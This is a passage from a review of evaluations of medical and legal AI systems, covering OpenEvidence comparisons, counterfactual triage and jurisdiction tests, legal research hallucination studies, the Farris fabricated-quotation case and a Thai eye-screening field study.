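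OpenEvidence had the best result on every criterion. Its win difference on accuracy, meaning the share of comparisons it won minus the share it lost, was 24.7 percentage points. Against GPT-5.5, for example, physicians judged OpenEvidence more accurate in 45.0% of comparisons, less accurate in 14.7%, and equally accurate in 40.3%. These figures don't measure how many answers were correct, since a physician could prefer one of two correct answers or one of two wrong ones, and the study gives no error rate for any product.

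Most of the preferences were also mild. When Feng and colleagues counted only ratings of "much better" or "much worse", the lead on accuracy fell to 9.6 points. Physicians who rated the same pair of answers often disagreed. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, they scored between 0.23 and 0.38 on four criteria and only 0.09 on how easy an answer was to verify. This disagreement makes single ratings unreliable, but it would not by itself give one product a consistent lead.

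Answer length affected the ratings. GPT-5.5 gave the shorter answer in 83.4% of its comparisons and came last on all five criteria. Each general model had a small positive win difference on accuracy when its answer was longer. But OpenEvidence still led by 17.2 points when its answer was shorter, so length cannot explain its whole advantage.

OpenEvidence's largest lead, 38.8 points, was in source quality. The physicians in the main analysis saw each answer without its citations, so they had to judge the sources by what the text mentioned. Lotan, Omar and colleagues (2026) checked 4,979 citations directly in *Reference quality of OpenEvidence across five medical specialties* and confirmed none as fabricated. They did not test whether the cited articles supported OpenEvidence's claims, which is what a doctor relying on an answer most needs to know.

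### Possible reasons for the disagreement

The two studies differed in almost every part of their design:

| | NYU study | Real-POCQi |
|---|---|---|
| Source of real queries | Users of one hospital's GPT service | Users of OpenEvidence |
| Graders | 12 physicians at one institution | 149 physicians, matched by specialty |
| Scoring | Each answer separately, from 1 to 4 | Two answers side by side |
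| General models | GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 |
| Better rated | General models | OpenEvidence |

Each team drew its real queries from people who already used one of the competing types of product. Rodman told Spichak that he uses OpenEvidence to look up something simple, such as a drug dose, and turns to a general model for a second opinion on a difficult case. If other doctors also choose tools this way, OpenEvidence's logs will contain many questions like the one in the Real-POCQi sample about what size distinguishes a lung nodule from a mass, and a hospital's GPT service will receive more of the questions that general models handle well. Each type of product may therefore have done best on the mix of questions that its own users send it.

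The source of the questions cannot fully explain the disagreement, because the two teams also reached different results on questions from HealthBench. In the NYU study, OpenEvidence scored at least 14 points below every general model on HealthBench. In Feng and colleagues' study, physicians compared answers to 187 HealthBench questions and favoured OpenEvidence on accuracy, with a win difference of 14.1 points. This lead was smaller than its lead on questions from its own users, as one would expect if the source of the questions mattered.

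The scoring method is a plausible cause of the reversal on HealthBench. Under a fixed list of criteria, an answer earns credit for each expected point it contains, while a physician comparing two answers can decide what matters in that case. The NYU team also used AI models to apply the criteria. Feng and colleagues tested AI judges by having three general models rate the same pairs of answers as the physicians. GPT-5.5 favoured its own answers, especially on accuracy, and its rankings correlated slightly negatively with the physicians' rankings. But the AI judges generally agreed with the physicians that OpenEvidence was best. Replacing physicians with AI judges therefore does not automatically put general models ahead, and the list of criteria may have contributed more to the reversal.

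New versions of the general models are less likely to explain the difference in results, because both studies tested Gemini 3.1 Pro, which did much better than OpenEvidence in one and worse in the other. OpenEvidence may have improved between the studies, but it has no public version numbers, so outsiders cannot tell how much it changed.

### Conflicts of interest

Investors valued OpenEvidence at $12 billion earlier in 2026, according to TechTarget's *General-purpose AI beats out specialized clinical AI in some assessments*, so the company has a great deal to lose from an unfavourable comparison. Spichak reports that it wrote to the editors of *Nature Medicine* to demand a retraction and a public apology. The company alleges that the NYU authors had an undisclosed conflict of interest. It claims that they had asked for access to its software to run a competing medical AI of their own, and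 that the paper appeared after the company refused. Oermann replied that the team stood by its results and had disclosed its relevant interests as the journal and the institution required. These statements do not establish whether the authors had a conflict that they should have disclosed.

UpToDate criticised the NYU study for its small sample, which others cannot reproduce, and for lacking a rigorous standard for what counted as a correct answer. The NYU team had published its scoring rules and some sample questions, but not the full set of questions.

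Feng and colleagues, none of whom works for OpenEvidence, disclosed that the company helped to plan the data collection for the Real-POCQi study, carried it out and paid the physicians. The company emailed 12,000 physicians, and 149 (1.2%) completed the evaluation. About half of the graders had OpenEvidence accounts. People who like a product may be more willing to answer emails from the company behind it, and may recognise the product's style even when its name is hidden.

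Feng and colleagues fixed their statistical plan in advance, analysed the ratings without knowing which product was which, and published the questions, answers and ratings. Graders without an OpenEvidence account preferred its answers on accuracy by 22.6 points, compared with 33.8 points among account holders, so familiarity may have enlarged the lead but probably did not create it. Other researchers can have the published answers graded again, but they cannot check from the published data how the company drew the questions from its logs.

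### How to settle the question

A fairer comparison would use questions collected from clinicians before they chose a tool. For example, doctors in several hospitals could record every question they wanted to ask over a week, and an independent team could put each one to all the products on the same day. Specialists whom no vendor had recruited or paid would then grade the answers. They could score the same answers both separately and side by side to test whether the scoring method reverses the ranking. They would also need to agree on the correct answer to each question, so that the study could report how often each product was wrong and count refusals separately.

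Independently recruited physicians could now regrade the public Real-POCQi answers, and researchers could put the same questions to newer models. Developers have released new general models since both studies, so the rankings may already be out of date. Even an up-to-date ranking would not show whether any of these products helps patients. Ghassemi told Spichak that there was not enough evidence to claim that they improve patient outcomes.

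Even a fair ranking would not show whether specialisation was the cause. OpenEvidence retrieves documents to answer questions, but its developers have not published which base model it uses or how they trained it, so it could run on a general model similar to its competitors. The general models in the Real-POCQi study could also retrieve outside documents by searching the web. The products may differ in their base models, document libraries, prompts and typical answer length, and any of these could have affected the ratings.

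To isolate the effect of specialisation, researchers would need to build four versions of one base model: one with medical fine-tuning, one with a medical library, one with both and one with neither. All four would answer the same questions under the same instructions about length and refusals. Only the companies can do this for their own products, but anyone can do it with open models. Dennstädt notes that the NYU team expects results could differ in narrow subfields, in complex local workflows or for models built for one institution, and TechTarget reports that the team suggests hospitals develop their own models from institutional data. Such a model could learn how one hospital writes its notes and organises its care, which general models have had little chance to learn from public text.

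## Experiments that keep the facts and change the context, in medicine and law

Researchers can study the effect of context by giving one model the same case twice and changing a single feature of the setting. If the answers differ by more than the model's usual variation from run to run, the changed feature is the cause. Comparing two products doesn't allow this conclusion, because any of the many differences between them could explain why their answers differ. Testing a model at a new hospital rarely allows it either.

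Whether a changed answer is an error depends on whether the altered feature is relevant to the question. A model should advise a patient with a severe asthma attack to go to hospital whatever the patient's race, but its answer about a tenant's rights should depend on the tenant's country. Researchers need to test both relevant and irrelevant features, because a model that ignored context altogether would pass every test of irrelevant features.

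The medical experiments mostly change features that should make little or no difference, while the legal ones mostly change features that should matter. Most of the systems tested are general language models. The main exceptions are ChatGPT Health, a consumer health service, and JurisMA, a research system for legal advice.

### Exam questions without the right option

Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, took 100 questions from MedQA and replaced the correct option with "None of the other answers". A clinician confirmed that this was now the right choice for 68 of them. The patient details and the wrong options stayed the same, so a model that worked out the original answer from those details should have chosen the new option.

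All six models did worse on the changed questions. DeepSeek-R1 fell from 92.6% to 83.8%, o3-mini from 95.6% to 79.4%, and Llama 3.3 70B from 80.9% to 42.6%. The other three lost between 26 and 37 percentage points. The researchers asked every model to reason step by step, but DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, whose developers had specifically trained them to reason, lost the least.

Bedi and colleagues interpret the drops as a sign that models match familiar patterns instead of reasoning. But the changed questions are also harder, because a model has to rule out every remaining option instead of just picking the best one. The study did not give the changed questions to doctors, so it is unclear how much their scores would also drop.

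Molfetta, Cocchieri and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophants in the Courtroom*, made the same change to legal and medical questions from MMLU, a collection of exams in many subjects. Gemini 2.5 Flash's average score fell from 87.3% to 51.8% in law and from 91.7% to 62.7% in medicine. When the researchers restored the right options but deleted the questions, Gemini still chose correctly 65.4% of the time in law and 52.2% in medicine, compared with 25% for guessing among four options. It must have recognised many correct options from their wording or remembered them from training. A high score on such an exam is therefore poor evidence that a model has used the facts of the case.

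### Sixteen versions of each patient

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health in January 2026. Among other things, it advises people how urgently they need to see a doctor, which is called triage. Within days, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues tested this advice (*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, 2026). They used 30 scenarios, each in two versions. One version gave only symptoms and medical history, and the other added findings such as blood test results.

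The researchers then varied four details in each of these 60 descriptions: the patient's race, the patient's sex, whether a comment played the symptoms up or down ("My friend said it's nothing serious"), and whether the patient faced an obstacle such as a lack of insurance or transport. The 16 combinations of these details produced 960 responses. ChatGPT Health had to recommend staying at home, seeing a doctor within weeks, seeing one within 24 to 48 hours, or going to the emergency department immediately.

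The comments had an effect only in borderline cases, where the physicians who set the standard accepted either of two neighbouring levels of urgency. In those cases, the comments raised the share of changed recommendations from 3.3% to 13.3%. However, 30 of the 32 changed recommendations were still at a level the physicians accepted.

Race, sex and obstacles to care had no significant effect. The data are compatible with under-triage (advice that is not urgent enough) being anywhere from 8 points less common to 14 points more common among Black patients than among white ones, so an important racial difference is still possible. The finding on obstacles is reassuring, because a lack of transport does not make an illness less dangerous and so should not make the advice less urgent. But the test did not examine whether patients could follow the advice, which was the problem in Li and colleagues'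 example of the patient who could not get to a cancer specialist.

Adding test results had the largest effects. It raised overall accuracy from 54.6% to 77.9%, mainly because normal results stopped ChatGPT Health from telling people with minor illnesses to see a doctor. But normal results seem to have done harm in one case, in which a 27-year-old patient reported thoughts of taking a lot of pills. A banner with a crisis line appeared in all 16 responses when the message contained only symptoms and history, but in none of the 16 when it also contained normal blood tests, which do not make suicidal thoughts any less dangerous. The banner is a feature of the platform, so the fault may lie in a separate safeguard rather than in the language model.

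### What the 52% figure measures

In the study, ChatGPT Health under-triaged emergencies in 33 of 64 responses (52%). All 64 responses were to four descriptions of two conditions, an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. In an additional test on stroke, severe allergic reaction, meningitis and a tear in the aorta, ChatGPT Health under-triaged none of 128 responses. The 52% therefore does not estimate how often it would under-triage emergencies in general. Ramaswamy and colleagues suggest that it recognises textbook emergencies but has trouble when the danger lies in how a condition will develop.

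The form of the answer also affects the error rate. In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) gave six general models the same 60 descriptions, each in the version with a white male patient and no added comments or obstacles. They kept the clinical facts and varied the wording of the message and the form of the answer. The table shows the results for the four emergency descriptions.

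| Wording of the message | Form of the answer | Emergencies under-triaged |
|---|---|---|
| Original | One of four letters, with an explanation | 17% |
| Original | Free text | 35% |
| In the style of a patient | Free text | 50% |
| In the style of a patient | One letter only | 21% |

In the original study, ChatGPT Health under-triaged one of these four descriptions, so the fair comparison for the figures in the table is 25%, not 52%.

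Every free-text answer that counted as under-triage was only one urgency level too low. For the diabetic patient without test results, the models typically advised checking glucose and ketones immediately, being seen that day, and going to the emergency department if the readings were high or the patient could not take them. Two AI judges had to assign such advice a single letter, and they often chose the one for "within 24 to 48 hours". Across all 60 descriptions, about 60% of free-text answers made the urgency depend on something the patient had yet to check or report. A test that ends after one message cannot show what the model would have advised next.

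Free text sometimes led to better scores. On an asthma case that Fraile Navarro and colleagues wrote, Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended emergency care in none of 25 runs when it had to choose a lettered option, but in all 25 when it could write freely. Two Claude models recommended it every time in both formats. The models wrote a new answer for each format, so the experiment cannot fully separate a change in the advice from a change in how the judges scored it. Some of the errors may also reflect disagreement among doctors, since the physician who checked a sample of the answers did not agree that the asthma patient had to go to the emergency department.

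The same team gave two general models the asthma and diabetic emergencies without test results, in all 16 versions of each. GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care every time. Claude Opus 4.6 recommended it for only 7 of the asthma versions and 9 of the diabetic ones, and its answers varied most when the message included a comment such as a friend's reassurance. Sensitivity to irrelevant context differs between models, so a result for one product is weak evidence about another.

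A model's stated confidence may not help detect such errors. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026), the chatbots under-triaged 23 emergencies and reported high confidence in every one. They also reported high confidence in 95.6% of all cases, so the rating barely helped distinguish wrong answers from right ones.

### The same case described by a lay person

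Patients have to decide for themselves which facts to mention, a choice the doctor has already made in a written test case. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) measured the difference in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, a randomised study of 1,298 people in the UK. Each participant read one or two of ten medical scenarios, then had to choose the right kind of care and name conditions that might explain the symptoms. Three groups consulted a language model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and a control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly search engines and trusted websites.

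When given the full text of the scenarios, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right kind of care in 56.3%. Participants who used the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right care in fewer than 44.2%. The control group did better than these participants at naming conditions and about as well at choosing care.

In conversations with participants, the models mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of cases, well below their score with the full text. In a sample of 30 conversations, 16 participants left important details out of their first message, and only 7 of those 16 supplied more later. Participants also often failed to pick out the right suggestion. The models offered an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, about a third of them correct, and the conditions in participants' final answers were correct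 only slightly more often.

The transcripts also contain contextual errors. One model gave a participant an incomplete US phone number and the Australian emergency number in the same conversation, although everyone in the study lived in the UK. Two other participants described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words. A model told one of them to lie down in a dark room and correctly told the other to seek emergency care.

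This comparison changes more than one feature, because a participant both describes the case and writes the final answer. The scoring may also have favoured the models. An answer counted as correct if it contained any relevant condition, and participants listed only 1.3 conditions on average, so a model that listed more would have been more likely to include one. Bean and colleagues collected their data in 2024, and newer models may ask better questions. But tests without people are a poor substitute for studies like this one. When a language model played the patient, it named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, and its results did not predict which scenarios real people found difficult.

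*CARE-Bench* (Hua, Na and Ayubcha, 2026) tested more recent models by varying how much the patient had revealed. A patient who writes only "I feel dizzy" has not given enough information for a decision. If the next message mentions weakness on one side of the body, the patient needs emergency care, but if it mentions a skipped meal and a quick recovery, self-care may be enough. The test has 500 cases with up to three stages each, and the researchers evaluated 11 models on 269 of those stages. The prompt told the models to be brief, safe and action-oriented. When the right response was to ask for more information, they did so in only 33.5% of answers.

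GPT-5.5 classified each answer under a single action, so some answers classified under other actions may also have contained a useful question. GPT-5.5 also helped write the cases, so any misjudgement it made could have affected both the cases and the scores.

### The same facts under three legal systems

In law, the right answer to the same question can change with the place or date, which is a clear case of concept shift. *CrossLex* (Yang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) presents a test based on the differences between Chinese, Californian and German law. The test contains 6,149 questions on 55 legal issues, in areas including contracts, consumer protection, crime, family and employment. Each set of facts is written without any hint of where the events took place.

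In one example, a 16-year-old buys a paid online membership. Under Chinese law, the contract's validity may depend on whether the minor's guardian ratifies it. In California, the contract may stand unless the minor cancels it. Under German law, it may require the legal representative's consent beforehand or approval afterwards. A model that applied the Californian rule everywhere would give a plausible but wrong answer for China and Germany.

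The test has three tasks based on such facts. In the first task, the model has to choose the right conclusion for one named jurisdiction. In the joint task, each option combines a conclusion for China, one for California and one for Germany, and the model has to choose the correct combination. In the matching task, the model receives a list of conclusions and has to assign the right one to each jurisdiction. An answer counts as correct only if all three assignments are right.

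| Model | One named jurisdiction | Joint task | Matching task |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 99.6% | 98.1% | 43.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 98.3% | 98.7% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100.0% | 99.1% | 40.5% |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 97.8% | 99.6% | 71.8% |
| GLM-5.2 | 97.8% | 99.1% | 62.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.1% | 97.0% | 27.6% |

Yang and colleagues conclude that models can identify plausible legal conclusions but often fail to match each one to the right legal system. If they are right, this matters most for questions that span several countries, such as one from a company with staff in all three. The models made almost no mistakes on the first task, which is closer to a user asking about a single place and naming it. None of the tasks covers a user who forgets to say where they live.

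### How much of the drop comes from the task

The joint task is easier because a model can reject an option as soon as it finds one wrong conclusion, which it can't do in the matching task. Even a model that knows the law equally well in both tasks should therefore score somewhat lower on the matching task.

The pattern of GPT-5.6's errors suggests that the format caused much more of its drop than this. In the matching task, it assigned the right conclusion to China 47.6% of the time, to California 46.6% and to Germany 50.7%. If these had been separate mistakes, it would have got all three right on only about 11% of questions:

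0.476 × 0.466 × 0.507 ≈ 0.11

It actually got all three right on 43.7%. If the scores cover the same questions, it averaged only about 0.25 correct assignments out of three on the questions it failed. Guessing from a list of four conclusions would do better. Gemini 3.1 Pro shows the same pattern. A model that confused two legal systems would usually still get the third right, so such complete failures suggest a problem with the answer as a whole, such as a misread instruction or a reply that the scoring program could not interpret.

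Llama 3.3 70B made a different kind of error, which looks like real confusion between legal systems. On the questions it failed, it averaged about 1.4 correct assignments out of three, and it scored much lower on China (42.4%) than on California (77.8%).

How the researchers selected the questions is another reason to doubt that GPT-5.6 lacked the legal knowledge. They included a question only if GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemini 3 Pro had all given the same answer and cited suitable sources. Legal reviewers then checked it. GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro failed more than half of the matching questions even though their immediate predecessors had agreed on the answers. The newer versions are unlikely to have lost so much legal knowledge. The selection also makes the near-perfect scores on the first task less impressive, because it removed questions on which the three models disagreed.

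Claude Opus 4.8's score of 86.9% shows that the matching task can be done. Researchers could find out how much of the other models' shortfall comes from confusion about the law by asking for the same three conclusions in free text and having lawyers read the replies.

### Citations, retrieval and fine-tuning

The models were less accurate at naming the legal sources for their answers. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered every question about a single named jurisdiction correctly, but its citations had an F1 score of 46.1 out of 100. GLM-5.2 had the best citation score on that task, at 67.9. A wrong citation makes even a correct answer slower for a lawyer to verify.

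Yang and colleagues tried two remedies. One was to add retrieval from the relevant country's law, which led to more correct answers in some settings but only slightly improved a combined score that requires both a correct answer and the right sources. The model still had to connect each provision with the right conclusion. The other was to fine-tune small models on part of the dataset, which substantially improved citations while the answers remained accurate.

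The fine-tuning result may not carry over to new areas of law. The researchers kept each set of facts entirely in either the training or the test data, but they wrote seven sets of facts for every legal issue. A model could therefore learn in training which statute governs purchases by minors, then cite it for a different minor in the test. A legal issue outside the 55 would be a harder test. The table also includes only general models, so the results do not show how commercial legal research tools, which have their own document libraries, would perform.

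### Laws that later laws repeal or amend

Concept shift over time is harder to notice than a difference between countries, because repealing a statute doesn't change its text. Molfetta and colleagues built a test, LEGAL-LINK-EU, from pairs of European Union legal acts dating from 1953 to 2025. In each pair, one act affects the other in one of seven ways, such as repealing it, implicitly replacing it, correcting it or extending its validity. The test's 1,127 multiple-choice questions are about the consequences.

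One question is which of two 1983 fishing regulations governed catches of saithe and herring on 30 December of that year. The newer regulation had replaced the quotas for saithe, but herring remained under the earlier one. A model that has learned only that a repeal took place could easily apply the newer regulation to both fish.

The models answered first from memory and then with both acts in the prompt. For comparison, they answered MedQA questions with and without background passages.

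| Model | EU law, from memory | EU law, with sources | Medicine, from memory | Medicine, with sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 70.5% | 97.5% | 86.9% | 89.7% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 62.6% | 92.5% | 84.1% | 86.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 46.7% | 68.0% | 62.6% | 63.7% |

With the sources, Gemini's score rose by 27 points in law and 3 in medicine. Part of the difference is that Gemini started with a higher score in medicine and had less room to improve. But it also corrected a smaller share of its errors there, about one in five, compared with about nine in ten in law.

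Molfetta and colleagues argue that the difference arises because medical knowledge describes a fairly stable physical reality that models have already learned, whereas the validity of a legal rule depends on other documents. The comparison does not establish this, because the models received different kinds of sources in the two fields. In law, they received the acts that the questions were about, and in medicine, they received background passages that another language model had generated. MedQA questions have also been public for years, while little has been written about legal topics such as the 1983 herring quotas. Supplying the source might help as much in medicine as in law if the questions were about a recent change to a little-known guideline.

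When given both acts, Gemini answered 98.8% of questions about repeal correctly, and it did equally well when the newer act replaced the older one without saying so. Llama 3.1 8B scored 62.1% in both cases. A capable model can therefore work out the effect of a repeal when it has the repealing act and a prompt telling it to examine how one text affects the other. A legal chatbot in use may have access only to the old statute, with nothing in the text to show that it is no longer in force. LEGAL-LINK-EU does not test whether a model would suspect a repeal in that situation.

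In a further experiment, the researchers altered the documents to support a wrong answer. For the fishing question, they made the new regulation appear to cover all species. Gemini's accuracy on EU law fell to 14.0%, below the 25% expected from guessing, and GPT-OSS 120B's fell to 13.4%. Although the prompt warned that details might be misleading, a lawyer who received a convincingly altered statute and could not look up the original might well make the same mistake. The result shows how much a system with a library depends on that library's accuracy, but it is weaker evidence of a flaw in the model's reasoning.

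Four of the seven models scored lower in medicine than in law, so law was not clearly more vulnerable. GPT-OSS 120B, however, did much better with altered medical passages, at 54.8%, than with altered legal ones.

### A Chinese legal adviser tested on Korean and US questions

JurisMA is a partial counterexample to the expectation that a system trained on one country's law will do badly in another, where the right answers may differ. To build it, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Query to Counsel*, fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter general model on Chinese legal consultations drawn from a collection of more than 43,000, and divided the work between several copies of the model. One copy lists the people, events, dates and legal issues in a question, others draft an answer and search for relevant statutes, and another checks whether the draft needs more work.

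The researchers tested JurisMA on Korean legal questions translated into English. Its F1 score was 69.7, and the next best of the nine methods with an F1 score had 46.2. The F1 score seems to measure whether a method found the right legal provisions, since methods without a search step don't have one. On another score, based on the words in the answer, JurisMA came second with 34.9, behind a method with 40.7. On 50 English questions about US legal rules, JurisMA scored 20.3 out of 100 for word overlap with the reference answers, and GPT-4o scored 10.1.

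These results are compatible with concept shift. Listing the parties and dates, then searching for the rule that applies, is useful in any legal system. The content of the rules does not transfer in the same way and must come from local documents or the base model's earlier training. The evidence for transfer is also limited because the score measures word overlap, which does not show that an answer is legally correct. Replacing "may not" with "may" in a statement of a rule barely changes the score but reverses the advice.

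A question involving a change in Chinese law shows more directly how JurisMA handles context. A man who had driven drunk in 2011, before this became a crime on 1 May that year, asked whether it would affect his child's application to an aviation school. JurisMA's answer cited the new offence, explained that it did not apply to earlier conduct, and concluded that the application would not be affected. GPT-4o's answer also placed the incident before the change, but warned that an administrative penalty might still matter to a school with strict background checks.

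Lu and colleagues judged JurisMA's answer to be better. But their notes on correcting the reference answer mention both the administrative penalty and the background checks, so GPT-4o's caution may have been justified. The man's question also included the most important context, which was that drunk driving was not yet a crime at the time. The task would have been harder if the user had not known that the law had changed.

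Legal tests can become outdated. Before evaluating JurisMA, the researchers reviewed 500 reference answers in LawBench, a widely used Chinese legal test, and found legal or factual errors in 340 of them. One answer cited outdated or inaccurate rules on medical insurance. Scoring against such an answer would penalize a system that correctly applied current law and could reward one that had learned the old rule.

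## Specialist systems in use: product tests, field studies and incidents

Researchers can design tests only for the difficulties they think of. Observing a system in use, with real inputs and a real workflow, also reveals difficulties they missed, such as an examination room that staff cannot darken or a lawyer who does not check quotations.

Observation of systems in use usually doesn't show how many cases could have produced an error. LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* reports nearly 1,000 documented cases in which lawyers or people representing themselves gave a court material invented by AI. Nobody knows how many people used AI for a court filing without such an error, so this figure cannot be turned into an error rate. Observation also tends to lack a control group, so when deaths fall after a hospital switches on an alert, as in the before-and-after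 study of Epic's sepsis model, something else may have caused the fall.

Product tests fall between experiments and observation. Researchers choose the questions, but they test the product that customers buy, with its own document library and search.

### Legal research products in 2024

In the spring of 2024, Magesh, Surani and colleagues put 202 questions to three legal research products that used retrieval-augmented generation (*Hallucination-Free?*, 2025). They registered the questions publicly beforehand, so they could not keep only those that the products got wrong. Eighty were general legal questions, 70 concerned differences between jurisdictions or recent changes in the law, 30 asked for simple facts such as the author of a judgment, and 22 contained a false premise.

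The researchers counted an answer as a hallucination if it contained a false statement or cited a source that did not support it. This definition is much broader than fabrication, because citing a real case from the wrong jurisdiction also counts. They classed an answer as incomplete if it was a refusal, an irrelevant reply or a correct statement without a citation. The last three columns give the causes they identified among the hallucinated answers, and one answer could have several.

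| Product | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Poor search results | Inapplicable authority | Reasoning error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 18% | 17% | 47% | 38% | 28% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 25% | 33% | 20% | 23% | 61% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 62% | 17% | 34% | 34% | 49% |

An authority was inapplicable if it came from the wrong jurisdiction or court, concerned a different statute, or had been overruled. This category is the closest to contextual error. Each product relied on an inapplicable authority in roughly 6% to 8% of its answers, calculated by multiplying the category's share of hallucinations by the product's hallucination rate. The products hardly differed on this measure, although Westlaw's overall hallucination rate was about twice the others'. Most of Westlaw's additional errors came from misreading documents that often seemed relevant. Its answers were also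 the longest, at 350 words on average, which gave them more chances to include a false statement.

The test deliberately included many questions about jurisdiction or date, but the hallucination rate for these was only slightly higher than for general legal questions. Context was one source of error among several.

In 2024, Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI both made a clear contextual error about abortion law. They presented the "undue burden" standard, which courts had used to judge state restrictions, as current law, although the US Supreme Court had overruled it in 2022. Lexis+ AI cited a real case that was still valid but described the old standard. Ask Practical Law AI cited three articles that all discussed the reversal, one of them in its title. Having the new law in the tools' libraries did not keep the old law out of their answers.

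Westlaw's database flags cases that later courts have overruled. In numerous answers, its AI product stated a rule from an overruled case without citing the case. Magesh and colleagues suspect that the software wrote the statement first and then suppressed any citation to a flagged case. If so, a safeguard against outdated law removed the citation that a lawyer would have needed to spot the error.

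Refusals are a more useful warning, but only if the remaining answers are more reliable. Ask Practical Law AI gave many incomplete answers because its library held only practice articles, not the full body of cases and statutes. Its direct answers were not significantly more trustworthy than those of GPT-4, which had no library.

The range of 17% to 33% does not estimate how often lawyers received false answers in 2024. Magesh and colleagues made the questions difficult on purpose, and only the vendors know what their customers ask.

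### Newer tests of legal tools

Lawyers and commentators still cite these percentages as if they described current products. LLRX's *Tracking hallucination marketing claims from legal tech vendors* calls people who cite them against vendors in 2026 "foolish and cringe", because the tools have improved so much. LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) notes that the study does not mention Westlaw's CoCounsel or Lexis's Protégé, the successors to the tested products.

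The criticism is fair when applied to the percentages. The study's more general finding, that a document library does not by itself prevent false answers, has held up better. LexisNexis has since changed "Hallucination-Free" to "Trustworthy" in the title of a 2024 article about its product.

The evaluation company Vals AI ran a more recent independent test of products as they were in July 2025. According to LLRX, three legal products scored between 78% and 81% for accuracy, ChatGPT with web search scored 80%, and lawyers scored 69%. These scores cannot be used to measure how much legal products have improved since 2024, because the questions and products were different. The test also included no products from LexisNexis or Thomson Reuters, the owner of Westlaw, so it did not cover the successors to the 2024 products.

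Accuracy in the Vals test fell by 14 points on questions that required a survey of the law in all 50 US states. The tools may have confused jurisdictions. But a survey requires many correct statements where an ordinary question requires one, so accuracy would probably fall somewhat even if the tools were equally accurate on each state's law. The matching task in CrossLex has the same ambiguity.

One of the studies that LLRX describes did have a control group. In this randomised trial, 127 law students completed legal tasks with the specialist tool Vincent AI, with OpenAI's o1-preview, or without AI. Students with Vincent AI, which had a legal library, submitted about as many hallucinations as students without AI. Those with o1-preview, which had no library, produced better analysis but introduced more hallucinations. The trial measured the students' finished work, after any corrections, which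 is closer to what a client or court receives than a tool's raw output.

### Invented quotations in a federal appeal

Those corrections depend on somebody checking. In *United States v. Farris* (2026), the Sixth Circuit, a US federal appeals court, describes how a lawyer did not check well enough. John Farris had pleaded guilty in a drug-trafficking case, and his court-appointed lawyer, Steven Howe, was appealing against an increase in Farris's sentence for playing a leading role. Howe had a staff member upload the case documents to CoCounsel, which produced a first draft of the brief, and then worked on the draft himself for six hours.

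The brief cited real sources but attributed three quotations to them that they did not contain. It also misdescribed two earlier cases. It said the court had reversed a similar increase in one case, but the court had upheld it. In the other, the court had set the increase aside, but only because of a question about how to count the participants. The brief quoted the court as finding no evidence that the defendant in that case had directed others, although the defendant had admitted doing so.

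The quotations in the *Farris* draft were fabricated, and its descriptions of the two cases would have been false in any court. These were not contextual errors, because both cases came from the Sixth Circuit itself and concerned the right section of the sentencing guidelines. *Farris* is therefore good evidence that a specialist product with access to the correct texts can still contribute to false quotations. It provides no evidence that such products apply the law of the wrong place or time.

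In this case, a lawyer could not safely rely on quotations from a product, even though it was linked to a trusted legal database. The judges noticed the problem themselves. They became suspicious because the brief's file name was "CoCounsel Skill Results", and they then could not find the quotations. The opinion mentions no warning from the software. The court removed Howe from the case, refused to pay him for the appeal and ordered new briefs, which delayed Farris's appeal.

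The court cited Magesh and colleagues to support its advice that lawyers should be careful even with tools from trusted providers. This is a reasonable use of an old study, because the advice holds as long as such errors occur, however common they were in 2024.

Court records probably overrepresent fabrications relative to contextual errors, because fabrications are easier to detect. Anyone with access to a legal database can search for a quotation and find that it does not exist. To notice that a real case no longer applies, a reader has to know or look up what later courts decided.

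### Eye screening in Thai clinics

*A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics for the Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy* (Beede, Baylor and colleagues, 2020) is a well-known field study of Google's eye-screening software in 11 clinics in Thailand. The software screens for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can lead to blindness. Nurses photographed patients' eyes, and the software assessed the photographs within minutes. It had been highly accurate on stored images, and it gave clear warnings when used in the clinics.

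In the first six months, the software rejected 21% of 1,838 images because they were not clear enough to assess. Many nurses worked in rooms they could not darken, so patients' pupils stayed small and the pictures came out poorly. A rejected picture meant a referral to a specialist, which could mean another trip on another day. Some nurses were frustrated when the software rejected a picture in which they could see no sign of disease. Slow internet connections caused further delays.

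This study showed that the software often gave no result, which can matter as much as a loss of accuracy. It is sometimes cited as proof that the software's accuracy collapsed outside the laboratory, but it did not measure that. Suppose a system finds 90% of disease in the images it accepts and rejects 21% of images, and disease is equally common in accepted and rejected images. If every patient with a rejected image sees a specialist who makes no mistakes, the programme finds about 92% of disease. If only half of them go, it finds about 82%. The software is equally accurate in both cases, and the difference depends on transport, cost and patients' willingness to travel.

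Contrary to what had been assumed, clinics could not routinely take pictures as good as those used in development. The nurses noticed first, because they had to retake pictures and explain referrals to patients. The software's quality check worked as a warning, but it left the problem to clinics and patients who had limited means of dealing with it.

### Operational design domains

Developers of automated vehicles have to specify in advance the conditions in which their systems may drive, called the operational design domain. California's regulations define this domain as the conditions in which the designers intend a system to work properly, including the area, type of road, speed range, weather and time of day.

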